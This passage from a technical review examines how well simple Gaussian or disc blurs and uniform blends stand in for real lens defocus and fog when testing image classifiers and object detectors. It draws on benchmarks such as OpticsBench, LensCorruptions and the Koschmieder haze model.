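The disc is itself an approximation, because light diffracts at the rim of the aperture. According to *Point Spread Function Estimation of Defocus* (2022), the real spot has a bright centre and soft edges, and a Gaussian can approximate it. Saadat (2026) argues for the Gaussian on theoretical grounds in *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices*. He calculated the transfer function of an ideal circular lens in light resembling sunlight and fitted a Gaussian to it for 1,225 combinations of focus distance, aperture, blur size and pixel size. The object's distance always differed from the focus distance by at most 10 per cent. Of these combinations, 157 had a mean error of at most 1 per cent and also met his other practical conditions.

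One of those conditions caps the width of the fitted Gaussian, which by the thin-lens formula keeps the blur circle to about 3 pixels, although the full set of combinations went up to 7. A disc first loses all contrast at a frequency of 1.22 divided by its diameter, and a sensor cannot properly record detail finer than 0.5 cycles per pixel. A disc less than about 2.4 pixels wide therefore reverses contrast only at frequencies too high for the sensor to record properly, and a Gaussian fits it well. But a 12-pixel disc reverses contrast at frequencies well within the sensor's range. Diffraction in the example camera spreads light over only about one pixel, which softens the rim of such a disc but does not turn it into a Gaussian.

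Saadat also averaged the error over frequencies up to 1 cycle per pixel. For the larger blurs, both curves are close to zero over much of that range, which lowers the average. His result supports using a Gaussian for a slightly out-of-focus lens but doesn't extend to the wrongly focused camera in the example, where every object of interest is far outside the 10 per cent range.

### What a disc leaves out

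#### Faults of real lenses

A real lens has several glass elements and never focuses light to a perfect point. In *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025) list the causes of these imperfections that matter for mass-produced cameras, including manufacturing tolerances, heat and ageing. Some faults, such as astigmatism and coma, smear detail more in one direction than in another. Glass also bends each colour by a different amount, so the red, green and blue channels blur differently. In one of the paper's examples, a flower's white petals stay white under a disc blur but gain reddish and bluish fringes under simulated lens faults.

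The blur also varies from the centre of the image to its edges. A simple lens focuses a flat scene onto a curved surface, so when the centre of a flat sensor is sharp, the edges are slightly out of focus. Müller, Brummel and Braun (2021), in *Spatial recall index for machine learning algorithms*, simulated this for a three-element lens and shifted its focus in both directions, as thermal expansion can. A shift in one direction did the most harm to a car's rear light near the centre, and the opposite shift to a person near the edge. A plain disc model would have blurred the centre and the edge equally.

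The 2018 defocus mutator from Carnegie Mellon used no specific lens model, so the 2018 comparison between Gaussian blur and defocus left out colour fringes, directional smearing and variation across the frame. It is unclear how much of this detail is needed to test a detector. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which a simulated three-element lens lowered a detector's average precision from 61 per cent to between 54 and 55 per cent. There was little difference between several approximations of the lens.

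#### Edges between near and far objects

Blurring each pixel by the right amount for its distance still gives wrong results where a near object overlaps a far one. If a worker in focus stands in front of out-of-focus trees, a program that spreads each tree pixel over a disc will spread some green onto the worker. In a real photograph, the worker's body blocks that light, so the outline stays sharp. *Boosting Monocular Metric Depth Estimation via Bokeh Rendering* (2025) notes that this method looks convincing where distance changes smoothly but often fails at such edges.

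The opposite case, where the worker is out of focus and the trees are sharp, is harder to simulate. The worker's outline becomes partly transparent because light from the trees just behind it still reaches some parts of the aperture. The photograph then contains bits of tree that a sharp picture would hide completely. No processing of the sharp picture can recover them, so a simulator has to invent plausible ones.

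The usual remedy is to sort the picture into layers by distance. *Dr.Bokeh* (2023) does this to stop colours bleeding across edges, and *Learning Lens Blur Fields* (2023) compares a layered method with two others on scenes where objects overlap. Lee, Kim and Cho (2026), in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, start with the farthest layer and add the nearer ones in turn:

Bᵢ = Pᵢ ∗ Cᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ ∗ Mᵢ) · Bᵢ₋₁

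Cᵢ is the colour of layer *i*, Mᵢ is a mask that equals 1 where the layer contains something and 0 elsewhere, Pᵢ is the point spread function for that distance, and ∗ stands for blurring. Bᵢ₋₁ is the picture built up from the layers behind. The blurred mask gives the share of the background that the new layer hides. It is 1 in the middle of the worker's body, where nothing shows through. It is one half exactly on a straight outline, so the pixel there gets half its light from the background.

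#### Light and stored pixel values

A lens mixes light, but an ordinary image file stores light levels on a curve that gives more of the available numbers to dark tones, where human eyes are more sensitive. In the standard sRGB format, an equal mix of black and white light has a value of about 188 out of 255. A program that averages the stored values of black and white gets 128, which stands for only about 22 per cent of the light of white. Blurring stored values therefore makes the borders of bright objects too dark. The tester can easily correct this by converting the values to amounts of light before blurring and converting them back afterward.

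This conversion can't correct the error caused by very bright objects. A headlight may be 20 times brighter than the brightest value the file can hold, but the file records it as plain white. If the lamp covers 10 pixels, blurring the image with a disc 12 pixels wide spreads its recorded light over about 113 pixels, leaving each at roughly 9 per cent of white. Real defocus would spread the lamp's actual light, which is bright enough to saturate the whole disc, so a lamp at night would look larger instead of fading.

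Gaussian blur also differs from defocus in its effect on noise. The sensor adds noise after the lens has blurred the light, so an out-of-focus photograph is still grainy. Blurring a finished picture smooths the noise too. A Gaussian with a width of 3 pixels removes about nine tenths of the noise if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. The blur test therefore gives a detector a cleaner picture than an out-of-focus camera would, which matters if the detector is sensitive to noise.

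### CLDefocus, a full simulation

Lee and colleagues built a pipeline that handles nearly all of these effects and used it to produce CLDefocus, a set of paired blurred and sharp pictures. They made the dataset to train deblurring networks, but the same steps would also serve as a contextual mutator for testing detectors.

The pipeline starts from a sharp RAW picture, the sensor's record before the camera processes it, and converts it to amounts of light. The neural network Depth Pro estimates the distance at each pixel from that one picture, so the method needs no stereo camera. The software then randomly picks one of 700 published lens designs and a focus distance. It sorts the pixels into layers, grouping distances whose blur circles differ by less than a pixel. By that rule, everything more than 6 metres from the example camera could share one layer.

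For each layer, the software traces rays through the glass elements of the chosen lens, then calculates how the light spreads as a wave between the lens and the sensor. An older method for this wave calculation took 45.1 seconds per point spread function. The software takes 0.018 seconds, which makes it feasible to produce 40,000 training pairs. After combining the layers from back to front, the software converts the result back to RAW format, adds sensor noise and applies the camera's normal processing. It also brightens saturated areas before blurring so that light from lamps spreads correctly.

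To find out which parts of the pipeline matter, Lee and colleagues removed them one at a time, trained a deblurring network on the resulting pictures, and tested it on photographs with real defocus. They scored the restored pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures in decibels how closely one picture matches another.

| Training pictures | Score on real photographs (dB) |
|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 24.74 |
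| One blur for the whole picture, ignoring distance | 24.54 |
| No camera processing or added noise | 23.49 |
| Gaussian blur in place of the lens's own | 22.34 |

The Gaussians had a width of half the blur circle's radius, as in the comparison above, and varied with distance. The shape of the blur thus mattered far more than its dependence on distance, although the division into simple and contextual mutators might suggest the reverse. Ignoring distance caused visible errors, but Lee and colleagues found them concentrated at edges where the blur changes abruptly, which take up little of a picture. The training pictures were also patches of only 384 by 384 pixels, many of which may span a narrow range of distances.

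The ranking may not hold for detectors. A deblurring network has to learn the blur's exact shape to undo it, while a detector only has to recognize objects in the blurred image. Detectors may also depend on those edges, since an outline is often the best evidence that a person is there.

Even this pipeline is imperfect, because its distance estimates can be wrong and its model of camera processing is simple. Its point spread functions also become less accurate towards the corners of the picture, so it leaves out the outer 30 per cent of the lens's field.

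### Where the differences disappear

A tester rarely needs the full simulation, because each difference between a Gaussian blur and real defocus becomes negligible under certain conditions:

- The dependence on distance is less than a pixel if everything of interest lies beyond the hyperfocal distance. It is also small if all the objects are at about the same distance.
- The shape of the disc hardly matters if the blur circle is narrower than about 2.4 pixels, or if the detector relies only on detail much coarser than the blur. For a 12-pixel disc, that means patterns that repeat every 20 pixels or more.
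- Directional smearing and variation across the frame are weakest near the centre of the picture and in well-corrected lenses. Colour fringes cannot appear in the pictures of a black-and-white camera, although the colours it records together may still have different blurs.
- Errors at the edges of overlapping objects disappear if both objects are beyond the hyperfocal distance, since a single blur then suits both. They remain if one of the objects is close to the camera.
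- Blurring stored values instead of light does little harm in low-contrast areas without lamps or glare. Converting the values first removes the error everywhere except around saturated pixels.
- The loss of grain is unimportant in bright daylight, when there is little noise to lose. At night, the tester can add noise again after the blur.

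## Tests of simple blur as a predictor of lens blur

Researchers have mostly tested the link between simple blur and lens blur one factor at a time. Some experiments change the shape of the blur but keep it uniform across the picture, others vary the blur with distance, and a few use photographs with real blur. Most of the networks in these experiments are classifiers, but the largest study also covers object detectors.

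### Discs and lens faults

In 2023, Müller and colleagues introduced OpticsBench, a set of blurs that imitate lens faults. They extended it to object detectors in their 2025 study of optical aberrations. The set includes astigmatism, coma and trefoil, which gives each point three lobes. Another category applies either defocus or spherical aberration, in which the rim of a lens focuses light at a different distance from its centre. Each fault comes in five severities, which the team matched to the uniform disc that represents defocus in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificially corrupted pictures.

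This comparison uses the disc as the proxy and the lens fault as the target. Both blur the whole picture by the same amount, so the experiment tests the effects of the blur's shape and colour but not the effect of distance.

The team ran eight detectors on 5,000 pictures from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object. It scored them out of 100 by mean average precision, which is the mean of average precision across the kinds of object and several overlap thresholds. The detectors averaged 46.8 on clean pictures and 25.7 on OpticsBench.

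Müller and colleagues also estimated how many points fixing every error of one type would add to the detectors' scores. For missed objects, the gain rose from 6.0 points on clean pictures to 14.4 on blurred ones. For wrong labels it rose from 2.7 to 5.3, but for badly placed boxes it fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.6. These blurs therefore mainly made the detectors miss more objects.

The study gives separate scores for each blur for one common detector, Faster R-CNN, which scored 37.8 on clean pictures:

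| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 26.8 | 22.5 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Astigmatism | 23.8 | 19.2 | 13.4 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Coma | 25.5 | 19.6 | 13.3 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| Defocus or spherical | 25.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 8.6 |
| Trefoil | 29.4 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 14.0 | 12.7 |

The disc predicts the level of the lens-fault scores fairly well here. Its score differs from the matched lens-fault score by 1.9 points on average, while the lens faults lower the detector's score by between 8 and 32 points. At every severity, however, the disc understates the harm of astigmatism, by up to 3.3 points, and overstates the harm of trefoil, by up to 5.3. If a developer accepts a loss of at most 16 points, Faster R-CNN passes the disc test at severity 2 with a loss of 15.3 but fails under astigmatism with a loss of 18.6.

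Detector rankings under the disc predicted rankings under lens faults less reliably. Müller and colleagues ranked nine detectors on COCO under the disc and under coma, and at severity 3 the correlation between the rankings was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They also ranked eight detectors on NuImages, a set of street scenes. At severity 2, Kendall's tau between the disc ranking and each of the four lens-fault rankings was 0.79, meaning about nine in ten pairs of detectors were in the same order. At severity 3, none of the four correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

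Eight detectors make only 28 pairs, and the NuImages scores at severity 3 were roughly between 22 and 29, so small differences in score could reverse the order of many pairs. The disc ranking also changed with severity. Between severities 1 and 4, RetinaNet rose from fifth place to first and Grid R-CNN fell from second to seventh. A tester who chooses the wrong severity can therefore pick the wrong detector even if the blur has the right shape.

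The centre of mass of the original coma blur was up to 1.7 pixels from the centre of its grid, so applying the blur shifted the whole picture slightly but left the annotators' boxes in place. Detectors scored consistently higher after the team recentred the blur, most obviously at severity 5. Without this correction, a tester would mistake the effect of the shift for a weakness of the detector.

### One hundred lens designs

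Real lenses combine several faults, usually in milder form. To test detectors on realistic combinations, Müller and colleagues made LensCorruptions. They sorted 718 published lens designs by sharpness and chose 100 at even steps from the sharpest to the blurriest. For each lens, they computed the blur at five distances from the centre of its field and applied it to 1,000 COCO pictures. They treated each picture as a small crop from a larger sensor and ignored the distance to objects, so the blur was uniform within each picture.

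These blurs were much milder than OpticsBench. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that OpticsBench blurs are larger than a whole picture would normally have in practice, although they may be realistic for small objects such as distant pedestrians. The table shows the scores on the 1,000 pictures and the share of its clean score that each detector kept:

| Detector | Clean | 100 lenses | OpticsBench | Kept, 100 lenses | Kept, OpticsBench |
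|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 58.9 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 86% | 65% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 51.9 | 43.2 | 29.4 | 83% | 57% |
| YOLOX | 50.6 | 43.8 | 30.6 | 87% | 60% |
| Mask R-CNN | 48.5 | 40.1 | 27.7 | 83% | 57% |
| Deformable DETR | 46.6 | 36.8 | 21.9 | 79% | 47% |
| RetinaNet | 41.0 | 34.4 | 23.9 | 84% | 58% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.4 | 18.4 | 77% | 45% |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 29.1 | 16.8 | 78% | 45% |

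The OpticsBench scores and the clean scores each put 27 of the 28 pairs of detectors in the same order as the lens scores. The share of its clean score that each detector kept under blur is a better test of whether the harsh blurs add any information. Ranking the detectors by the share they kept on OpticsBench correctly predicts which detector kept the larger share with the 100 lenses for 25 pairs, compared with 22 when ranking by clean score. This suggests that a harsh uniform blur test measures something about blur resistance in detectors. The OpticsBench score averages several blurs, so this is not evidence for the disc alone.

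The 12 classifiers in the same study gave the opposite result, with OpticsBench scores a worse guide to choosing a classifier for the 100 lenses than clean scores. Clean scores put 60 of 66 pairs in the same order as the scores with the lenses, while OpticsBench scores did so for only 53. Using the shares kept, the counts were 58 for clean scores and 50 for OpticsBench. A large vision transformer came first on OpticsBench but only sixth with the lenses. Transformers held up unusually well under heavy blur, but most of the lenses did not blur pictures that heavily.

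Sharpness predicted the difference between lenses quite well. The eight detectors' average score correlated at 0.84 or higher with a lens's MTF50 averaged over the field. A developer can therefore use measured sharpness to estimate roughly how much a lens will lower a typical detector's score. But this estimate is an average over the field. The detectors lost 6.0 points on average with the blur from the centre of the lens, and 11.2 with the blur from near the edge. A uniform blur based on the centre would underestimate the loss for people near the edge of the picture by almost half.

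### How weak the "weak proxies" are

Müller (2022) tested twelve classifiers and found that accuracy differed by more than 5 per cent between realistic lens blurs and matched ImageNet-C blurs. Müller and colleagues (2023) tested about 70 classifiers and concluded that disc blurs are "only weak proxies" for robustness to lens faults. The main evidence on ranking was the average tau of 0.276 reported earlier.

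The 2025 study reports similar values for the 50 best classifiers. At severity 4, the taus between the disc ranking and the four lens-fault rankings were between 0.19 and 0.22. After the team excluded networks with special robustness training, tau rose to 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.36 for defocus or spherical aberration, and 0.29 for trefoil, but fell to 0.06 for coma, which left no detectable connection between the disc and coma rankings.

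At face value, these results support the conclusion. But they don't show that the disc is an especially bad proxy, because the lens faults predicted one another about as badly. With all networks included, the taus between pairs of lens faults ranged from 0.16 to 0.32, so replacing the disc with a realistic coma blur would have done little to help predict the ranking under astigmatism.

The low taus are also hard to reconcile with other results in the two studies. The 2025 study reports taus of only 0.09 to 0.22 at severity 1, but it also says that clean accuracy roughly predicts the ranking at severities 1 and 2. If clean accuracy roughly predicts the ranking under every blur, the rankings under different blurs must also resemble one another.

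The 2023 supplement lists separate accuracies under each blur for five networks that the team trained in the same way, which allows a small check. Pairing every network with every other across four lens faults and five severities gives 200 comparisons. The disc scores tie in four of these. In the other 196, the disc ranks the two networks in the same order as the lens fault 179 times (91 per cent), a tau of about 0.83. All the reversals are between DenseNet161 and EfficientNet or between MobileNet and ResNeXt50, and each involves two networks that scored within about 3 points of each other under the disc.

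The check suggests that the disc can separate clearly different networks, and that the low taus may come partly from networks with similar scores. But it covers only five networks, one of which, ResNet101, is far ahead of the rest, so it can't overturn a result for 70. The low taus could also come from an error in computing them, which another team could check by rerunning the benchmark's public code and recounting the pairs.

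Even the high agreement among these five networks is weak evidence for the disc test, because their clean accuracies also put about 91 per cent of the pairs (183 of 200) in the right order. The disc test therefore added nothing useful to the clean scores for ranking these networks.

Disc blur was more useful for predicting the level of accuracy. Over the same 100 combinations of network, fault and severity, accuracy under the disc differed from accuracy under the lens fault by 3.2 percentage points on average. The disc overestimated accuracy most for EfficientNet at severity 2, where accuracy was 46.4 per cent under the disc but 36.5 per cent under astigmatism. Accuracy was lower under astigmatism than under the disc for every network at every severity, so a tester could reduce this error by subtracting a margin from the disc result when predicting accuracy under astigmatism.

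### A Gaussian blur and a disc of equal width

The same supplement contains results for Gaussian blur, which makes it possible to compare the two blurs directly. At severities 2, 3 and 4, ImageNet-C uses discs with radii of 4, 6 and 8 pixels and Gaussians with widths of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. By the rule from the previous section, that the Gaussian's width should be half the disc's radius, these blurs spread light equally far. The accuracies at severity 3, in per cent, were:

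| Network | Clean | Gaussian, width 3 | Disc, radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 82.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| DenseNet161 | 79.2 | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| EfficientNet | 78.0 | 36.1 | 32.2 |
| ResNeXt50 | 77.4 | 29.2 | 25.3 |
| MobileNet | 76.2 | 30.7 | 26.3 |

Every network scored higher under Gaussian blur than under disc blur at all three severities, by between 2.6 and 4.7 points. This makes sense, because a disc removes more medium-sized detail than a Gaussian of the same variance. The gap is steady enough that subtracting 3.7 points from the Gaussian score predicts the disc score to within about a point for all five networks at all three severities. That correction comes from these same scores, so it could be less accurate for other networks.

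The Gaussian ranking predicted the disc ranking slightly better than the clean ranking did. Over all five severities, the Gaussian ranking ordered 46 of 49 untied pairs correctly, compared with 42 for the clean ranking. MobileNet and ResNeXt50 account for most of the difference. ResNeXt50 was more accurate on clean images, but MobileNet was more accurate under disc blur at every severity and under Gaussian blur at all but the lightest.

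Matching the blurs by severity number would have given a worse result. At severity 1, the Gaussian has a width of 1 pixel, which is too narrow to match the disc's radius of 3 pixels, and accuracy is 11 to 14 points higher under the Gaussian. At severity 5, the Gaussian is slightly too wide, and the disc is the milder blur. A tester who compared the blurs only at severity 1 could easily conclude that the blur's shape has a very large effect, when most of the gap comes from its size.

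These two tests are the most direct evidence that a Gaussian blur can substitute for a uniform defocus disc, but both used classifiers, not detectors, and blurred every part of the image equally.

### Adding distance

In *3D Common Corruptions*, Kar and colleagues tested whether their depth-aware defocus matched that of Adobe After Effects, an expensive commercial tool. They used computer-generated indoor scenes with exact distances, from the Hypersim dataset, to produce 200 images with either the near or the far part of the scene in focus. They ran a single network that estimates which way each surface faces. Across images, the network's errors under depth-aware defocus had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors under After Effects defocus. The correlation with After Effects was weaker for a flat defocus disc.

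The comparison is close to case prediction because it concerns which images will cause large errors. The contextual mutator does better, as expected if distance determines which parts of an image become blurred. However, the task is estimating surface direction, not detecting objects. It requires an answer at every pixel, while a detector can miss a blurred background completely and still find everyone in the foreground. After Effects blur is also simulated, so a correlation of 0.80 with it does not establish how well either mutator predicts errors on real out-of-focus photographs.

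The same study gives the average errors of seven surface-direction networks on the flat corruptions, the geometric corruptions and the After Effects images. The flat and geometric corruptions rank the networks identically, and both rankings agree with the After Effects ranking on 20 of 21 pairs of networks. The average over flat corruptions was therefore just as good as the geometric average for choosing a network, although flat defocus was worse at identifying difficult images.

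The seven networks differ greatly, so they are easy to rank. Three of them had trained on flat corruptions, and the averages cover noise and other effects as well as blur. Among classifiers with robustness training, Kar and colleagues found broadly similar trends on flat and geometric corruptions, but some differences between training methods disappeared on the geometric ones. The training method ANT, for example, did better than AugMix on flat corruptions but about the same on geometric ones.

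For pictures without measured distances, Kar and colleagues used MiDaS, a network that estimates relative distance from a single picture. They corrupted 1,280 images of scanned indoor scenes twice, once with true distances and once with the estimates, and the errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. MiDaS had not trained on those scenes, so the result is encouraging for use on ordinary photographs. It doesn't show how well the method works in an orchard, where thin branches and gaps between leaves create many abrupt changes in distance.

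### What a simple blur still saves

Depth-aware defocus adds little computing time. Kar and colleagues measured 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images on one GPU, compared with 0.54 seconds for flat defocus. For 100,000 images of the same size, the difference is about four minutes.

The 0.87 seconds probably excludes the time to estimate distances, because the training pictures in that study came with distance data. But a tester has to estimate the distances only once per picture and can reuse them for every focus setting. The CLDefocus pipeline already works from single pictures in this way. The lack of a stereo camera was a strong reason to use Gaussian blur in 2018 but is a much weaker one now.

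Simple blur is also easier to set up and check. A Gaussian blur has one setting, its width, while a depth-aware mutator needs a focus distance, an aperture and a focal length. To support a physical claim such as "focused at 10 metres", the mutator also needs distances in metres, which MiDaS does not supply. The tester has to check the distance estimates too, particularly around people's outlines, where a mistake can blur part of a person who should be sharp. For an old collection of pictures from unknown cameras, the tester may have to guess these settings, and guessed settings would make the test look more realistic without making it more accurate.

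Simple blur is still a sensible first test, and it may be enough if everything of interest is beyond the hyperfocal distance. If people work close to the camera, the computation needed to account for distance is no longer a good reason to ignore it.

### Photographs with real blur

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs covering 100 ImageNet classes, as a real-world counterpart to the artificial blurs in ImageNet-C. Classifiers that coped better with the artificial blurs also tended to be more accurate on the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues presented this as evidence against earlier speculation that robustness to artificial corruptions would not carry over to real ones.

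This evidence is stronger than agreement between two simulations, because the blur being predicted is real. It mainly supports predicting how classifiers rank. A real blurry photograph has no sharp version taken at the same moment, so nobody can measure how much the blur itself reduced accuracy. Such photographs may also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, for example because people took them in poor light or of moving subjects. Classifiers with higher clean accuracy also tend to do better on both simulated and real blur, so some of the agreement may have little to do with blur.

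Robustness on artificial pictures also does not always carry over to real ones. In the same work, Hendrycks and colleagues found that some training methods helped with changes in texture and local image detail but not with other changes, such as geography. No method they tested improved robustness consistently.

*A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi, 2023) reports that 100 ImageNet classifiers struggled on real pictures with quality problems. This confirms that poor image quality is a problem for classifiers in practice, but it doesn't show that performance under artificial blur predicts performance on these pictures. Showing that would require testing the same classifiers under artificial blur and comparing the two sets of results.

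None of these experiments tested object detectors on photographs taken with an out-of-focus lens. The detector studies used COCO and NuImages pictures with computed blur, and the studies that used real photographs tested classifiers. Concluding that Gaussian blur predicts how a detector will perform with a misfocused lens therefore requires combining evidence from detection and classification.

### Which results conflict

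The correlation of 0.80 for depth-aware defocus doesn't conflict with the low taus for discs. Kar and colleagues compared images within one network, while Müller and colleagues compared networks, and a proxy can work for one comparison and fail for the other. The blurs in Kar and colleagues' study also differed mainly in how they treated distance, which Müller and colleagues left out completely.

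The disc can predict performance levels with small errors and still rank networks poorly. An error of 3 points is small compared with a 40-point drop from blur, but it is enough to reverse the order of two networks that are only 2 points apart. The disc may therefore be useful for deciding whether a detector is acceptable, but it may not help in choosing between two leading detectors.

The low taus and the result from real photographs are harder to reconcile, because both concern the ranking of ImageNet classifiers. It is surprising that artificial blurs predict the ranking on photographs with uncontrolled blur when a disc can't predict it under a carefully matched lens fault. One explanation is that Hendrycks and colleagues used several kinds of artificial blur, which could average out the peculiarities of each. Another is that their classifiers differed more in overall quality, which would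 make the ranking easier to predict. It would help to run the same classifiers on the disc, the lens faults and the photographs, and compare the share of clean accuracy that each classifier keeps.

The clearest conflict is within the work of Müller and colleagues, where the taus are near 0.2 but the accuracies of the five networks show 91 per cent agreement. The choice of networks could explain this, but until someone recounts the rankings for the full set, the taus are weak evidence that discs and lens faults rank networks almost independently. The individual scores are more reliable. Even after careful matching, a disc can understate the harm of astigmatism by 3 points for a detector and by 10 for a classifier.

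## Uniform blends, haze and real fog

A uniform blur can approximate defocus when everything of interest lies beyond the hyperfocal distance, because the blur then hardly changes with distance. Haze has no such distance. Each extra metre of air removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so a person 100 metres away is always fainter than one 50 metres away. A uniform blend therefore matches haze only under much narrower conditions.

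### The two equations

A uniform blend computes each pixel of the new picture *I* from the same pixel of the clear picture *J*:

*I* = (1 − α)*J* + α*C*

*C* is a flat colour, usually grey, and α is its share of the result. The standard model of haze, known as Koschmieder's law, is

*I* = *J* · *t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = exp(−β*d*)

Here *t* is the *transmission*, the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera, and *d* is the object's distance. β is the haze density per metre. *A* is the airlight, the daylight that droplets in the air scatter towards the camera.

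The two equations are identical if *C* equals *A* and 1 − α equals *t* at every pixel. Since *t* depends on distance, the second condition requires everything in the picture to be equally far away. This is nearly true of pictures taken straight down from a high-flying drone and of close crops of a single object. *DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking the robustness of image classifiers, uses a uniform blend for haze and states this assumption. Objects in view of a camera on a tractor or car range from a few metres away to the horizon, so the assumption fails badly there.

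Weather services describe fog by its visibility, the distance at which transmission falls to 5 per cent. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018) gives visibility as 2.996 divided by β. Fog by definition has a visibility under 1 kilometre, so β is at least about 0.003 per metre.

### A 50 per cent blend in fog

In fog with a visibility of 200 metres, β is about 0.015 per metre. The table compares this fog with a 50 per cent blend.

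| Distance | Light left in fog | Light left in the blend | Blend that would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 86% | 50% | 14% |
| 46 m | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 m | 47% | 50% | 53% |
| 100 m | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| 200 m | 5% | 50% | 95% |

The blend matches the fog only at about 46 metres. It obscures nearer objects too much and farther ones too little. At 100 metres, it preserves more than twice as much of the light from a person as the fog would, so a detector that finds the person in the blended picture may still miss them in fog. A fast vehicle needs to detect people at that distance early. The errors at short and long range can also cancel in an average, so the blend may predict the overall miss rate well but not which people the detector will miss.

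Even at 46 metres, the match covers only the person and not what is behind them. Suppose a worker stands 46 metres away in front of trees at 150 metres. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the trees have a brightness of 0.2 and both the airlight and the blend colour are 0.8. The difference in brightness between the worker's coat and the trees is then:

| Coat | Clear picture | 50% blend | Fog |
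|---|---|---|---|
| Light (0.8) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Dark (0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The fog turns the trees almost the same pale grey as the light coat, so the worker nearly disappears. The blend leaves five times as much contrast between the coat and the trees. Haze can also create contrast, while a uniform blend can only reduce contrast that already exists. The dark coat is invisible against the trees in the clear picture and in the blend, but in fog it stands out as a silhouette.

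A cautious tester might therefore use the 78 per cent blend, which matches the fog at 100 metres and obscures anyone nearer too much. This removes most of the false assurance, but the light coat would still have a contrast of 0.13 with the trees, about twice its contrast in the fog. Reducing the contrast to 0.06 requires an 89 per cent blend, which matches the fog at the distance of the trees.

If the tester knows roughly how far away each labelled person is, it is better to blend each image at several strengths and score each person only at the strength that matches their distance. This needs one distance per person instead of one per pixel, and the tester can estimate it from the height of a standing person's bounding box. The method does not correct the haze on the background.

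### Fog patterns that ignore distance

The "fog" corruption in ImageNet-C and the benchmarks based on it lays a random cloudy texture over the picture, so some patches fade more than others. Unlike haze, the texture has no connection to the scene, so a thick patch may cover a worker at 10 metres while a thin one covers a worker at 40. Over a large test set, near and far people lose about the same amount of contrast on average, which is also the error in a uniform blend. The texture also adds soft bright and dark shapes that an even fog would not have.

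Another shortcut is to set fog density by position in the frame. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detectors at ten fog strengths, with the thickest fog at the centre of the picture and the thinnest near the edges, and calls this pattern a heuristic. On a straight road it can resemble haze, because the far end of the road is often near the centre. But a pedestrian crossing directly in front of the car is also near the centre and would get the thickest fog despite being close. For a drone against the sky, position in the frame is almost no guide to distance.

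Texture fog and centre-weighted fog both vary across the picture, but they are still simple mutators because the variation does not follow the scene.

### What the haze model leaves out

The haze equation is still a large simplification because it assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere. Real fog drifts in banks, and its density often changes with height. In patchy fog, a worker 30 metres away can be harder to see than one 60 metres away in another direction. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes several earlier simulators that add smooth random variation to the density, including one that also models its change with height.

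The equation also assumes that light scattered out of its path is lost and that the glow replacing it has no structure. But droplets deflect much of the light only slightly, and some of it reaches the camera after several deflections, which puts a halo around headlights and softens fine detail. Fog also lights a scene from all sides, which softens shadows, but a simulator that starts from a sunny picture leaves the hard shadows in place. A simulator can follow light through many deflections by solving the equations of radiative transfer. Mohamed and Huang cite one such program from 2025, which they say needs a lot of memory and time.

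Fog can also leave water droplets on the lens, which *DeepCert* lists among the causes of blur, so a detector used in fog may need a blur test as well as a haze test. A detector that is robust to each effect alone may not be robust to both together.

A subtler error is that the haze equation is applied to a finished picture, so it reduces the sensor noise along with the contrast, whereas a real camera adds its noise after the fog has reduced the contrast. Suppose a worker's coat differs from the trees right behind it by 40 brightness levels, and the camera's noise is about 4 levels. At 100 metres in the 200-metre fog, 22 per cent of that difference remains, or about 9 levels. In a real picture, that is only about twice the noise. In the simulation, the noise also falls, to about 0.9 levels, so the difference is still ten times the noise, as it was in the clear picture. A network that has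 learned to amplify weak contrast could therefore detect the worker in the simulation but miss them in real fog. A uniform blend has the same flaw, and as with blur, the tester can reduce it by adding noise afterwards.

#### Errors in distance and airlight

Any error in the distances a haze mutator uses also affects the haze it adds. If the software places an object at 62.5 metres instead of 50, the calculated transmission in the 200-metre fog falls from 47 to 39 per cent. That error is modest, but distance errors at people's outlines do more harm, as they do in simulated defocus.

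Estimating the distance of the sky is a common problem. Mohamed and Huang compared Depth Pro, the single-picture network that CLDefocus also uses, with Marigold-DC, which fills the gaps between measurements from a laser scanner. At distances up to 120 metres, 97 per cent of Marigold-DC's estimates were within 25 per cent of the true distance, compared with 81 per cent of Depth Pro's. But the scanner gets no returns from the sky, and Marigold-DC placed parts of it only 40 to 50 metres away. In the 200-metre fog, about half the sky's own light would then remain visible above a road that had almost vanished. Depth Pro put the sky in the same picture between 2,224 and 10,000 metres away. The width of that range doesn't affect the fog, because transmission is practically zero throughout it.

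*Foggy Cityscapes*, the best-known set of synthetic fog pictures, has faults of this kind. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) created it by adding fog at five densities to clear street scenes from Cityscapes, using distances from stereo pictures. *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* reports that the colour textures of some surfaces leaked into the transmission, and that a newer method better preserves the edges between near and far objects. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids missing distances by starting from computer-generated streets. It also warns that the depth stored in driving datasets is not the distance the light travels. Stored depth is measured straight ahead, so an object 30 degrees to one side with a stored depth of 50 metres is 58 metres away.

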